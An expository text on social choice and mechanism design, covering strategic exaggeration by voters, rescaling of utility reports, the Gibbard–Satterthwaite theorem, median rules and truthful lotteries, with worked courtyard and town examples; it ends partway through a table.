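Governments sometimes ask people what they would pay for a public good, such as cleaner water in a lake, and add up the answers to decide whether the good is worth its cost. The economists Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, call a question consequential if the respondent thinks the answers might influence what an agency does and cares about the result. If either condition fails, no answer serves the respondent better than another, and the theory of incentives can't predict what they will say.

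If a question is consequential, the best answer depends on its format and on what people think the agency will do with the replies. Suppose the agency asks whether to clean the lake for $50 in extra tax per household, and a larger share of "yes" answers makes the clean-up more likely. This works like a majority vote between two options. Someone who values the clean lake at $70 should say yes, and someone who values it at $30 should say no.

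If the money would instead come from voluntary donations, both people have a reason to say yes, because their answers make a fundraising campaign more likely and they can decide later to give nothing.

Asking "What is the most you would pay?" creates the same problem that Ann, Bo and Cy had. If respondents expect to pay $50 each and think the agency will compare total reported value with total cost, someone who values the lake at $70 has an incentive to name a huge sum, and someone who values it at $30 has an incentive to name zero. If they expect to pay whatever they report, both have an incentive to understate. Asking a second yes-or-no question at a different price suggests that the cost is not fixed, so a respondent may refuse $50 in the hope of a lower price. With three or more options on the list, a respondent whose favourite has no chance of winning may do better to choose another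 option.

Researchers measure hypothetical bias by comparing what people say they would pay with what they pay when the money is real. In a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 83 such comparisons, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) found that the median ratio of stated to actual values was 1.35. A minority of the ratios were much larger.

This average overstatement of value is not quite the same as strategic exaggeration. A respondent who knows a question is hypothetical gains nothing by inflating the answer, so carelessness or a wish to seem generous may explain much of the difference. When the real payment is a voluntary donation, people may also give less than the good is worth to them because they hope others will pay for it.

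### When strategic voting raises welfare

Because people voted strategically, the town got a car park instead of the more valuable garden. That example was built to show a loss of welfare, so it isn't evidence of how often such losses occur.

Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, used computer simulations to compare strategic with honest voting. Each simulated election had three candidates and 2,001 voters with randomly drawn utilities. Strategic voters saw a noisy poll, estimated which ties were likely, and cast the ballot with the highest expected gain. Lehtinen counted how often the winner was the candidate with the highest total utility, whom he calls the utilitarian winner. Surprisingly, under plurality voting, where each person votes for one candidate, strategic voters elected the utilitarian winner significantly more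 often than honest voters did. Under approval voting, the utilitarian winner usually won whether people were strategic or not.

Strategic voting can help because the decision to support a second choice depends partly on how good that second choice is. Suppose a voter values her favourite at 1, her second choice at m and her least favourite at 0. By the formula for the value of an extra unit of score, she should approve her second choice if

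p(second, last) × m > p(favourite, second) × (1 − m),

where each p is the relative likelihood of a tie between those two candidates. If both ties are equally likely, she should approve whenever m is above one half. Voters who like their second choice a lot will approve it, while those who barely prefer it to the worst will not, so a candidate with broad appeal collects more of these extra votes.

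In one set of simulations in *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting* (Lehtinen, 2010), voters who ranked candidate x second valued x, on average, three quarters of the way up from their least favourite to their favourite. For those who ranked candidate y second, the average was one quarter. When polls showed only first choices and voters were fairly unsure of them, about 87% of the first group approved x as well as their favourite, but only about 12% of the second group approved y. Candidate x was nearly always the utilitarian winner, but won only about a third of these simulated elections under honest plurality voting, because plurality votes don't show how much voters value their second choice.

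Strategic voting can easily improve on honest plurality voting, because a ballot that names one candidate doesn't record how strongly the voter prefers that candidate. Compared with honest scores on a common unit, strategic voting could only do harm, because those scores would always elect the utilitarian winner. Lehtinen did not simulate summed scores, but his approval voting results still bear on them because the two methods are strategically equivalent in large elections. Those results suggest that exaggeration by everyone need not lower total utility much under a utilitarian rule, provided the elections resemble the simulated ones.

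That resemblance depends on several assumptions, perhaps the most important being that voters are uncertain. If the voter above thinks a tie between her second choice and her least favourite is 99 times as likely as one between her favourite and her second choice, she should approve the second choice for any m above 0.01. If the odds are reversed, she should approve it only for m above 0.99. Either way, nearly everyone in her position votes the same way, so the ballots no longer reflect intensity. This is why Laslier's model, in which a single tie dominates each decision, leads to the majority's choice, while Lehtinen's often leads to the utilitarian one. Lehtinen also found that the utilitarian winner won less often when voters had very high confidence in their polls. He considers such confidence unrealistic in large elections, and the limited precision of his probability tables may explain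 part of the result.

Lehtinen also made all six possible rankings of the three candidates equally likely for each voter, so the candidates usually had nearly equal numbers of first choices. Differences in intensity can easily decide such close elections. In the town, by contrast, two thirds of residents have the same favourite, parking. Residents with Ben's or Cleo's utilities would approve only parking even if they thought every tie equally likely, because they value their second choice at 4, below the 4.5 average of the other two options. Parking would therefore still win. When there are only two options, nobody has a second choice to approve, so Ann cannot show through strategic voting that she cares more than Bo and Cy.

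Under plurality voting, the utilitarian winner was elected considerably more often when polls reflected how strongly people felt about each candidate, and more often still if voters refused to abandon their favourite for a second choice less than a fifth of the way up their utility scale. Lehtinen argues that real voters get some information about strength of feeling from a candidate's reputation for moderation or the fierceness of the opposition. Approval voting depended less on such information.

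Lehtinen drew all voters' utilities from the same range, so his results might depend on how he compared utilities between people. To test this, he stretched the utility scales of some groups of voters and shrank those of others. This changed how often the utilitarian winner won, but strategic behaviour remained relatively beneficial.

### When only some people exaggerate

In the 2008 simulations, either everyone was strategic or nobody was. Lehtinen's later paper mixed strategic and non-strategic voters. When half the voters, chosen at random, were strategic, the results lay between those of the two pure cases. When only voters with particular rankings were strategic, the utilitarian winner usually won less often. Approval voting was more sensitive to this than plurality voting, although Lehtinen had expected it to be little affected. Strategic voters approve far fewer second choices, and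 when only some groups do so, the candidates they stop approving lose more votes than their rivals do.

Such mixtures are likely if many people report honestly out of habit, a wish to express themselves or a dislike of lying. The French ballots best support the wish for self-expression. Voters who gave no candidate the top grade gave up influence so that their grades would reflect their opinions. Sylvain Spinelli, who heads a French association that campaigns for graded ballots, told Laslier in an interview that these voters were "abstaining just a bit".

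The evidence for a dislike of lying is weaker. Some theorists assume that people are "partially honest", meaning that they tell the truth whenever a lie would gain them nothing. But under the normalized median, many of Puppe and Rollmann's participants told lies that gained them nothing. Participants may not think they are lying when they misstate a target the experimenter gave them, though, so these results are weak evidence of how people behave when asked for their own views.

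Exaggeration is also more effective when most other people report honestly. Suppose 100 people score two options, A and B, on a scale from 0 to 10. Sixty people prefer A by 4 points and forty prefer B by 4 points. With honest scores, A wins by 240 points to 160. If 14 of B's supporters instead report a gap of 10 points, B's side contributes 14 × 10 + 26 × 4 = 244 points, and B wins. Each of the 14 has two and a half times the influence of an honest voter. B's 40 supporters gain 4 points each and A's 60 supporters lose 4 points each, so welfare falls by 80 points.

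If exaggeration were equally common on both sides, it would do no harm here. If a quarter of each group reported a gap of 10, A would get 15 × 10 + 45 × 4 = 330 points and B would get 10 × 10 + 30 × 4 = 220. If all 100 people exaggerated, A would win by 600 to 400. The harm in this example arises because A's supporters report honestly more often than B's, and they can undo it by exaggerating too. After the 14 have exaggerated, B leads by only 4 points, so a single supporter of A can reverse the result by raising her reported gap from 4 to 10.

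## Rescaling every report to a common range or variance

If people gain influence by writing large numbers, an obvious remedy is to put everyone's numbers on the same scale before adding them up. Range normalisation subtracts the lowest number in a person's report and divides by the distance between the highest and the lowest:

range score = (u − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

Everyone's favourite option then scores 1 and everyone's least favourite scores 0. Variance normalisation subtracts the person's average and divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from that average:

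variance score = (u − mean) / standard deviation.

Every report then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Under either formula, Ada gains nothing by doubling all her numbers or adding 100 to each. Both formulas divide by zero if someone rates every option the same, but such a report can't affect the result.

Here are the courtyard ratings after range normalisation.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Total |
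|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Playground | 0.75 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.08 |
| Parking | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Parking wins, and it also wins after variance normalisation, with a total of 1.30 against −0.36 for the garden and −0.94 for the playground. If the original ratings were honest and used a common unit, choosing parking is a mistake, because the garden was worth 17 points and parking 14. Rescaling removes Ada's advantage whether her numbers are large because she exaggerated or because she cares more.

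With only two options, rescaling removes all information about how much people care. Range normalisation turns every report into a 1 and a 0, and variance normalisation turns it into +1 and −1. The rule is then equivalent to majority voting, as with the capped reports of Ann, Bo and Cy, and is therefore strategyproof.

### The case for equal ranges

Adding up utilities after range normalisation is called relative utilitarianism. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives it from a weaker version of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that no reasonable-looking rule can turn people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking if it must satisfy "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Under this condition, whether the group ranks the garden above parking may depend only on how each person ranks those two. Dhillon and Mertens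 mainly drop the part of the condition that prevents the strength of people's preferences from affecting the group's preferences. When people have preferences over lotteries, relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions.

They argue that a rule must violate Arrow's condition to compare intensities using people's preferences alone. We can tell how much Ada prefers the garden to parking only by adding a third option, such as the playground, and seeing where it falls between them. This is also why rescaling amounts to majority voting when there are just two options.

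Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. It starts from a gap in Harsanyi's theorem, which allows the weights in the sum to depend on everyone's preferences in any way. For example, a social planner could give extra weight to people with unusual tastes to protect minorities. Suppose the planner moves one percentage point of probability from Ada's worst outcome to her best. Börgers and Choo measure the weights by how many points the planner would have to move from Ben's best outcome to his worst to cancel this out.

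They place three conditions on the exchange rates, besides requiring the planner to respect unanimous preferences. The rate between Ada and Ben may depend on their own preferences but not on Cleo's. It must stay the same if people change their minds only about redundant options, which everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the others. And the planner must treat people symmetrically. These conditions force every exchange rate to be 1, so taking Ada from her worst outcome to her best counts exactly as much as doing the same for Ben. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so the three neighbours would need at least nineteen possible uses for their courtyard.

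Börgers and Choo offer these conditions as a possible description of how planners choose, and do not argue that planners ought to follow them. The derivation uses only Ada's and Ben's preferences over lotteries, so it also can't show that they have the same amount at stake.

### The case for equal variances

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that equal ranges do not give people an equal say. Suppose there are ten options. Gus rates five of them 1 and the other five 0. Hana rates one of them 1, one 0 and the other eight 0.5. Their ranges are equal, but Gus has a gap of 1 between the options in 25 of the 45 possible pairs, while Hana has a gap of 1 in only one pair and 0.5 in 16 more. Gus will therefore have more influence in most contests. Rescaling both sets of ratings to a variance of 1 compensates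 by stretching Hana's scale more, so that the distance between best and worst options becomes about 4.5 for her and 2 for him.

Most of the paper is about the parallel problem of how to weigh moral theories when one is unsure which is true. In one example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. If both theories are given the same range, a lie is as bad under the second as those ten billion lives are under the first, so Sophie should not lie even to a murderer who has come for her family.

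Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two formal arguments for equalizing variance. One treats each report as a point in space, with one coordinate per option. Reports that rate every option equally have no influence and lie along a straight line, so a natural measure of a report's influence is its distance from that line. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so reports with equal variances are equally far from the line. But if we measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, instead of ordinary straight-line distance, the same argument supports equal ranges. They prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but concede that this argument is not enough by itself.

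The other argument is based on how much a person should expect to gain from a little extra weight if they know nothing about the other reports. The chance that this weight reverses the order of two options is proportional to the gap between the person's scores for them, and so is the benefit of a reversal. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the gap squared. The variance determines the average squared gap across all pairs of options, so giving every report the same variance equalises the expected gain. If we counted only the chance of a reversal, we would equalise the average gap instead.

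### Misreporting on a common scale

Range normalisation produces the same kind of ballot as scoring options from 0 to 1, so a voter in a large election still does best to push each middle option to one end of the range. Under variance normalisation, doing this can shrink the gaps between the voter's other ratings. If Ada raises her rating for the playground from 8 to 10, she increases its lead over parking, but she also increases the variance of her report. The formula then scales down all her ratings, and the garden's lead over parking falls from 2.35 to 2.12.

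Whether the move is worthwhile depends on which ties are likely. Suppose all three possible ties are equally likely, and Ada's influence on each is proportional to the gap between her reported scores for the two tied options. We can then find the value of a report by multiplying each score gap by the matching gap in her true utilities and adding the three products.

| Ada's ratings for garden, playground, parking | Value under range normalisation | Value under variance normalisation |
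|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 2 (honest) | 13 | 30.6 |
| 10, 10, 2 | 14 | 29.7 |

The two columns use different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Exaggeration helps the voter under range normalisation, but under variance normalisation no report does better here than the honest one. When all ties are equally likely, the value of a report is proportional to its covariance with the voter's true utilities, and among reports with the same variance, the one that matches those utilities has the highest covariance.

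Honesty can also be optimal when some options are more likely to be in contention than others. This requires that each option has a weight, that the chance of a tie between two options is the product of their weights, and that the rule uses the same weights to calculate everyone's mean and variance. But voters must share the beliefs built into the rule. In a real election they read different polls and interpret them differently, and the organisers would have to choose the weights before knowing which options were serious contenders.

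When the weights are wrong, variance normalisation rewards people for pretending not to care about options that can't win. Suppose Ed is rating five proposals for an empty building, and polls show that only the library and the market have a chance. The rule still gives all five equal weight when it calculates the variance of his ratings.

| | Cinema | Library | Gym | Market | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
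| Ed's true utility | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Honest variance score | 1.55 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.31 | −1.55 |
| Best variance score | 0 | 1.58 | 0 | −1.58 | 0 |
| A best range score | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Ed's strong feelings about the cinema and the warehouse use up most of his variance, so his honest report puts the library only 0.62 above the market. If he claims to be indifferent among the three hopeless proposals, he can raise this gap to 3.16, about five times as much. Suppose the other residents' reports put the market 2 points ahead of the library. Then the market wins by 1.38 if Ed is honest, and the library wins by 1.16 if he makes the false claim.

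Range normalisation also lets Ed increase this gap fivefold, from 0.2 to 1, while still giving the cinema the top score and the warehouse the bottom one. Under variance normalisation, however, his best report gives the cinema, his favourite, the same score as the warehouse, which he likes least, and a lower score than the library.

Smith finds the same strategy in a voting system where the squares of each voter's scores must add up to 1. In his model of large elections, a voter's best ballot gives about 0.71 to the front-runner they prefer, −0.71 to the other front-runner and 0 to everyone else. If all voters do this, the winner is generally the same as under strategic plurality voting. A compromise candidate who is third in the polls gets a 0 from each of these voters, even if most of them prefer that candidate to either front-runner.

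The result also becomes erratic when the front-runners are evenly matched. Suppose 501 voters exaggerate in favour of A over B, and 499 exaggerate in favour of B over A. All of them give a third option, C, a score of 0, so their reports contain almost no information about how good they think C is. After variance normalisation, A has a total of about 2.4. If two more voters rate C at the top and A and B equally at the bottom, they add 2.8 to C's total and take 1.4 from A's, so C wins.

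Range normalisation is probably the safer choice when many people vote strategically, although variance normalisation gives better incentives under its assumptions. Strategic ballots under range normalisation are approval ballots, so voters can approve a promising third option without weakening their support for one of the front-runners. In Lehtinen's simulations, approval voting usually elected the utilitarian winner even when everyone voted strategically.

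### Changing the list of options

The range and variance of a person's ratings depend on which options are on the list, so adding an option can change the result even if the new option has no chance of winning. Suppose someone proposes a chicken run for the courtyard. Ada rates it 5, while Ben and Cleo hate it and rate it 0. Nobody changes any other rating.

| | Range total before | Range total after | Variance total before | Variance total after |
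|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 1.33 | 2.17 | −0.36 | 1.47 |
| Playground | 1.08 | 1.92 | −0.94 | 0.81 |
| Parking | 2 | 2 | 1.30 | 1.14 |
| Chicken run | – | 0.38 | – | −3.41 |

The garden now wins under both methods. Ben and Cleo dislike the chicken run so much that rescaling shrinks the gaps between their scores for parking and the garden. Ada could have proposed the chicken run for this reason. Ben and Cleo could respond by rating it 3 instead of 0, which would restore their influence under range normalisation, but they would then be hiding a real dislike.

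Adding near-copies of an option can also change a voter's influence under variance normalisation. If Fay loves one option out of ten and is indifferent between the other nine, her favourite scores 3.33 more than the rest. If an organiser adds eight slight variations on it, she loves nine options out of eighteen, and the gap falls to 2. Under range normalisation, the gap is 1 in both cases.

One response is to calculate the range or variance over all the options that people might face, not just those in the current decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this the broad version and prefer it to the narrow one, which rescales each decision separately. They prove that every narrow method can produce cycles. With two options at a time, narrow rescaling amounts to majority voting, which can cycle. Suppose three people rank the options garden, playground, parking; playground, parking, garden;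 and parking, garden, playground. The garden then beats the playground, the playground beats parking and parking beats the garden, each by two votes to one.

The broad version also allows a decision to matter more to one person than to another. Ann's 6-point preference would count for more than Cy's 1-point preference if it was large compared with her gaps in other decisions. But to apply it, we would need to know how each person feels about a huge range of hypothetical options, and how much weight to give each one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that their method would often be hard to use, because they mean it as a standard for correct decisions, not a practical procedure. The weights would also have to be the same for everyone, even if people disagree about which decisions are likely to arise. And people could still gain influence over the decisions they expect to face by claiming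 not to care about the others.

### A convention for comparing people

Rescaled scores could be an estimate of how strongly people really feel, a fair way of counting people whose feelings differ in strength, or a convention to use when no true comparison exists. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish these three purposes without choosing between them. Scores rescaled separately for each decision are hard to accept as estimates, since proposing a chicken run can't have changed how much Ben wants a parking space. They can still work as a convention, because a group that can't agree whose stakes are larger might reasonably decide to give everyone's report the same range.

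That agreement wouldn't give people a reason to report honestly. *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, a post about another way of rescaling, lists an incentive to submit one's true utility function among the desirable properties that the method "may or may not have". *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel 1998) studies the division of goods by relative utilitarianism when people can report any utility function that rises with the amount they receive and has no increasing returns. One equilibrium of this game gives the same division as a market in which everyone has an equal income and spends it according to their true preferences. That division may well be fair, but it generally isn't the one relative utilitarianism would choose if people reported honestly.

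## Truthful rules without payments

A group could use a strategyproof rule, under which nobody ever gains by misreporting, instead of correcting people's reports afterwards. Without payments, very few rules are strategyproof, and those few make little or no use of how strong people's preferences are.

### Choosing from a menu

Suppose Bo and Cy have sent in their reports and Ann hasn't. The outcomes Ann can bring about by varying her report form a menu. Bo's and Cy's reports determine what is on the menu, and Ann's report selects an item from it. Under a strategyproof rule, her honest report must select the item she likes best, since otherwise she could do better by sending a different report. Conversely, if everyone always gets their favourite item from a menu they can't influence, nobody can gain by lying. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz,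 Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result and traces it to work by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg in 1990.

Now suppose there are two options, A and B, and the rule may use chance. Each item on Ann's menu is then a probability p that A wins. Her expected utility from that item is

p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B) = u(B) + p × (u(A) − u(B)).

If Ann prefers A, the last bracket is positive and she does best with the highest p on the menu. If she prefers B, she does best with the lowest p. The size of the gap affects how much she gains from a higher or lower p, but not which p is best for her. As long as she prefers A, a strategyproof rule must therefore give her the same p whether she prefers it by 6 points or by 0.1. The same is true of Bo and Cy, so we can change everyone's intensities one person at a time without changing p. The outcome can depend only on who prefers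 which option.

This makes some mistakes unavoidable. With the original numbers of +6, −4 and −1, A is better by 1 point. If Ann's number were +1 instead, B would be better by 4 points. A strategyproof rule must give A the same probability p in both cases, so its expected loss is 1 − p points in the first case and 4p points in the second, which can't both be zero.

Bayesian incentive compatibility, the looser standard of honesty, doesn't help much. If Ann is unsure what Bo and Cy will report, each report she could send gives her an average chance of getting A. The formula above applies to these averages, so her average chance can't depend on how strongly she prefers A. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) shows that under mild conditions on people's beliefs, the utilitarian rule is not Bayesian incentive compatible.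 Giving people unequal weights doesn't change this, unless one person has all the weight.

If there are three or more options and the rule never uses chance, Ann's menu is just a set of options, and her favourite among them depends only on her ranking. So a strategyproof rule without payments can respond to how strongly people hold their preferences only if there are at least three options and the rule sometimes chooses at random.

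### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Truthful rules are hard to design even when people report only rankings. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may rank the options in any order, every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite of the options that can win.

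Some versions of the theorem assume that the rule is unanimous, meaning that an option wins if everyone ranks it first. The menu argument shows why this follows from the conditions above. If an option wins under some set of reports, it is on Ada's menu, so it still wins if she switches to any ranking that puts it first. It is then on Ben's menu, so it still wins if he does the same, and so on until everyone ranks it first.

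We can prove the theorem for two people and three options by looking at what Ada's menu may contain. If Ben ranks the garden first, the playground second and parking last, the garden must be on Ada's menu, because she can get it by ranking it first.

Suppose the only other item is parking. If Ada ranks the playground first, parking second and the garden last, she gets parking, which Ben likes least. But Ben could then claim the playground is his favourite. Both reports would put it first, so it would win, and Ben would gain by lying.

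Suppose instead that the only other item is the playground. Ada gets the playground if she reports parking, playground, garden, and the garden if she reports parking, garden, playground. Now suppose Ben changes his ranking to garden, parking, playground. If Ada reports parking, playground, garden, Ben can't get the garden, because he would have got it before if he could. He can get parking, because Ada ranks it first, so parking wins. If Ada reports parking, garden, playground, Ben can still get the garden, so the garden wins. But if that is Ada's true ranking, she prefers parking, and she can get it by swapping the garden and the playground on her ballot.

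Ada's menu must therefore contain either Ben's favourite alone, in which case Ben gets his way, or all three options, in which case Ada gets hers. Which case applies can't depend on Ben's ranking, because he would then sometimes gain by submitting a different one, so the same person always gets their way.

Ninjbat (2018), in *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, proves the result for any number of people. He calls a group decisive if an option wins whenever all its members rank it first. By unanimity, the whole population is decisive. Ninjbat then shows that any decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller one. He supposes that one member and all outsiders rank option A first and B last, while the rest of the group rank B first and A last. Either A or B must win. If B wins, the rest of the group have prevailed even though everyone else ranks B last, and he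 proves that this makes them decisive in general. If A wins, he uses a third option in a longer argument to show that the single member is decisive. Repeating this step eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, the dictator.

### The median rule

The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order, but some rankings are implausible when a group is choosing a quantity. Someone who wants to spend 40 on a project is unlikely to prefer 90 to 50. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has an ideal amount, or peak, and likes amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin described the strategyproof rules for such preferences when people report only their peaks. The best known chooses the median reported peak.

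Under averaging, the five people who want 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 all had reason to exaggerate at some point. The median of their honest reports is 40, and their menus show why none of them can improve on it.

| Person's peak | Outcomes the person can bring about | Best of these |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 to 60 | 40 |
| 30 | 40 to 60 | 40 |
| 40 | 30 to 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 30 to 40 | 40 |
| 90 | 30 to 40 | 40 |

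The person who wants 60 is above the median of 40, so reporting 100 changes nothing, and reporting less than 40 would lower the result. Groups can't gain by lying together either. To push the result above 40, at least one person who wants 40 or less would have to report more than 40, and that person would end up worse off.

Whether the median is good for welfare depends on how people's losses grow with distance. If everyone loses 1 point per unit of distance from their peak, the total loss is 100 at the median of 40, and no other outcome does better. At the mean of 48, the total loss is 108. If losses are the squares of the distances, the mean minimizes the total loss instead. The median also doesn't account for differences in how much people care. If the person who wants 90 loses 10 points per unit while the others lose 1, the total loss is 550 at the median but only 210 at an outcome of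 90.

Moulin's other rules take the median of the reported peaks together with some fixed numbers. Renault and Trannoy's formula for the equilibrium of the averaging game has this form, with 20, 40, 60 and 80 as the fixed numbers. A group that now averages exaggerated reports could therefore ask for honest ones, apply the formula, and get the same result. This is an example of the revelation principle, and here it even yields a strategyproof rule, although welfare is no better than before.

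### Rules that use chance

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked whether drawing lots would allow better rules. He proved that every strategyproof rule that turns rankings into probabilities is a random mixture of rules, each of which either uses only one person's ballot or restricts the choice to a fixed pair of options. He gave some examples, which he called "unattractive". A group can draw one ballot from a hat and choose the option at the top of it, draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them, or toss a coin to decide which of these methods to use.

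For the three neighbours with the original courtyard ratings, drawing a ballot and drawing a pair of options happen to give the same lottery. Parking wins with probability two thirds and the garden with probability one third, so the average welfare is 15 points. Always choosing the garden would give 17, and even picking one of the three uses at random, without using the ballots, would give 15.3.

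Drawing a pair of options can also give a bad result when everyone agrees. If all three neighbours ranked the garden first, the playground second and parking last, the playground would still win whenever the garden wasn't drawn. Gibbard showed that with three or more options, random dictatorship is the only truthful rule that never picks an option when everyone prefers the same other option. Under this rule, each person has a fixed chance of being the one whose favourite wins.

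Random dictatorship with equal chances treats people equally and gives nobody a reason to lie, but it never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, imagine 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but all have the same second choice. Suppose each voter values the favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.99 and everything else at 0. The second choice would give everyone 0.99, but random dictatorship always picks one voter's favourite, so each voter gets 0.001 on average.

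Asking for utilities instead of rankings doesn't make such compromises possible if the rule must be both strategyproof and unanimous. In an unpublished 1980 paper, Aanund Hylland proved that with at least three options, random dictatorships are the only rules that meet both conditions, even when people report cardinal utilities.

Suppose Ada's favourite is the garden and Ben's is parking. Both like the playground almost as much as their favourite and value the other's favourite at 0. A sensible rule might give the garden a 40% chance, the playground 20% and parking 40%. Now suppose instead that Ada likes the playground best, the garden almost as much and parking not at all, while Ben's preferences stay the same. In their proof of Hylland's theorem, Dutta and colleagues show that because Ben likes the playground almost as much as parking, these two favourites must share nearly all the probability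 in fixed proportions, which are half each if Ada and Ben have equal influence. Ada then has about a 50% chance of an outcome she likes. If she pretends that the garden is her favourite, that chance rises to 60%.

The second Ada gains by lying because the garden is almost as good for her as the playground. Dutta and colleagues also consider a coarser scale on which different utilities must be some minimum distance apart. If that minimum is a quarter of the range, the garden is worth at most 0.75 to her. Her lie then gives her at most 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5, which is no better than honesty, and they show that a strategyproof rule can give the compromise a 20% chance. As the minimum shrinks towards zero, so does the chance that such a rule can give to a compromise.

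Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, similarly requires truthfulness only from voters with certain utilities. One such rule chooses an option outright if all voters but one rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. Voters can't gain by lying under this rule if they prefer their first choice to their second by at least as much as their second to their last. Ada's original utilities of 10, 8 and 2 don't meet this condition, so she may do better by ranking the playground above the garden to make the playground certain to win. Lederer also proves a limit on truthful rules that never choose an option everyone likes less than another. If some voters may be nearly indifferent between their two favourites, such a rule can't guarantee an option a chance of winning much above its share of first places.

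### Lotteries that reward accurate intensities

Without the unanimity requirement, a truthful rule can respond to intensity. Ehlers and colleagues give a simple example with one person and two lotteries. One lottery gives her best option a chance of ¼, her middle option ¼ and her worst ½. The other gives them 0, ¾ and ¼. Her expected utility from the first lottery minus her expected utility from the second is

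¼ × [(best − middle) − (middle − worst)].

She therefore picks the first lottery if the difference in utility between her best and middle options is bigger than the difference between her middle and worst. Ada, with utilities of 10, 8 and 2, would pick the second, which is worth 6.5 to her against 5.5 for the first. Her choice shows that the playground is closer in value to the garden than to parking for her, and she has no reason to hide this.

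A menu with only two lotteries reveals very little. Feige and Tennenholtz (2011), in *Responsive Lotteries*, designed menus on which each pattern of intensities has its own best lottery, so that the honest report is the only optimal one. For three options, a particularly simple version rescales a person's utilities so that the best option is worth 1 and the worst 0. If she reports a value of x for the middle option, the chances are

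(4 − x²)/6 for the best, (1 + 2x)/6 for the middle and (1 − x)²/6 for the worst.

If the middle option is really worth t to her, her expected utility is (4 − x²)/6 + t × (1 + 2x)/6. Its slope in x is (2t − 2x)/6, which is positive when x is below t and negative when x is above t, so she does best by reporting the true value, x = t.

Feige and Tennenholtz also have a rule for any number of options, which they call the spherical lottery. We can write it with the variance scores from the discussion of rescaling. With n options, each option's chance is

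1/n + (its variance score) / (n × √(n − 1)).

Here is what happens if Ada gives an honest report or changes her rating for the playground.

| Ada's ratings for garden, playground, parking | Garden | Playground | Parking | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 2 (honest) | 56.4% | 42.6% | 1.0% | 9.07 |
| 10, 10, 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 9.00 |
| 10, 2, 2 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.33 |

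Honesty is optimal for the same reason it is under variance normalisation when all ties are equally likely. But here Ada's beliefs about ties don't matter, because the lottery sets the probabilities.

To make a group decision, the neighbours could draw one person by lot and apply the spherical lottery to that person's report. With their original ratings, the garden would win about 31% of the time, the playground 26% and parking 44%, for an average welfare of 15.2 points. The method's weakness is that with n options, none can have a chance above 2/n. Even if all three neighbours loved the garden, it would win at most two thirds of the time, and with ten options the limit would be 20%.

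Feige and Tennenholtz mention, but don't recommend, other truthful lotteries that choose a person's favourite almost every time. For example, the group could carry out the chosen person's favourite with probability 99% and use the spherical lottery otherwise. But if Ada were the one chosen, she would lose only about 0.0007 points by overstating the playground's value at just under 10. The closer such a rule comes to always choosing favourites, the less reason people have to report their intensities carefully.

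These lotteries also reveal only the pattern of a person's utilities, not their overall scale, since doubling all of Ada's utilities wouldn't change her choice from any menu. Ehlers and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule can depend on the scale, except in rare cases where a person is indifferent between items on the menu. They also show that if small changes in utilities must never cause large changes in the lottery, the rule can't depend on intensity at all. The spherical lottery fails this condition because when a person is nearly indifferent among all the options, tiny changes in their utilities can change their lottery greatly.

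### How much welfare a truthful rule can guarantee

Truthful rules can't use the scale of people's utilities, so in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013) have each person's utilities run from 0 to 1. They then ask how much of the best possible welfare a truthful rule can secure. They divide the average welfare a rule produces by the welfare of the best option, and look for the preferences that make this ratio lowest. These are their results for three options and many voters.

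| Strategyproof rule | Guaranteed share of the best welfare |
|---|---|
| Pick an option at random | 0.33 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.50 |
| Majority vote between two random options | 0.50 |
| Best rule that uses the ranking on one random ballot | 0.610 to 0.611 |
| Best rule that uses everyone's rankings | 0.616 to 0.641 |
| Best rule that uses the scores on one random ballot | above 0.660 |
| Any strategyproof rule | below 0.94 |

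Random dictatorship does worst when it misses a popular compromise. Suppose half the voters like A best and half like B best, each group values the other's favourite at 0, and everyone values C at just under 1. Random dictatorship never chooses C, so it gets only about half of the possible welfare. The rule that guarantees more than 0.660 combines random dictatorship with the three-option lottery described above. Asking for intensities therefore improves on rankings, but not by much.

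The limit of 0.94 comes from an example with three voters.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
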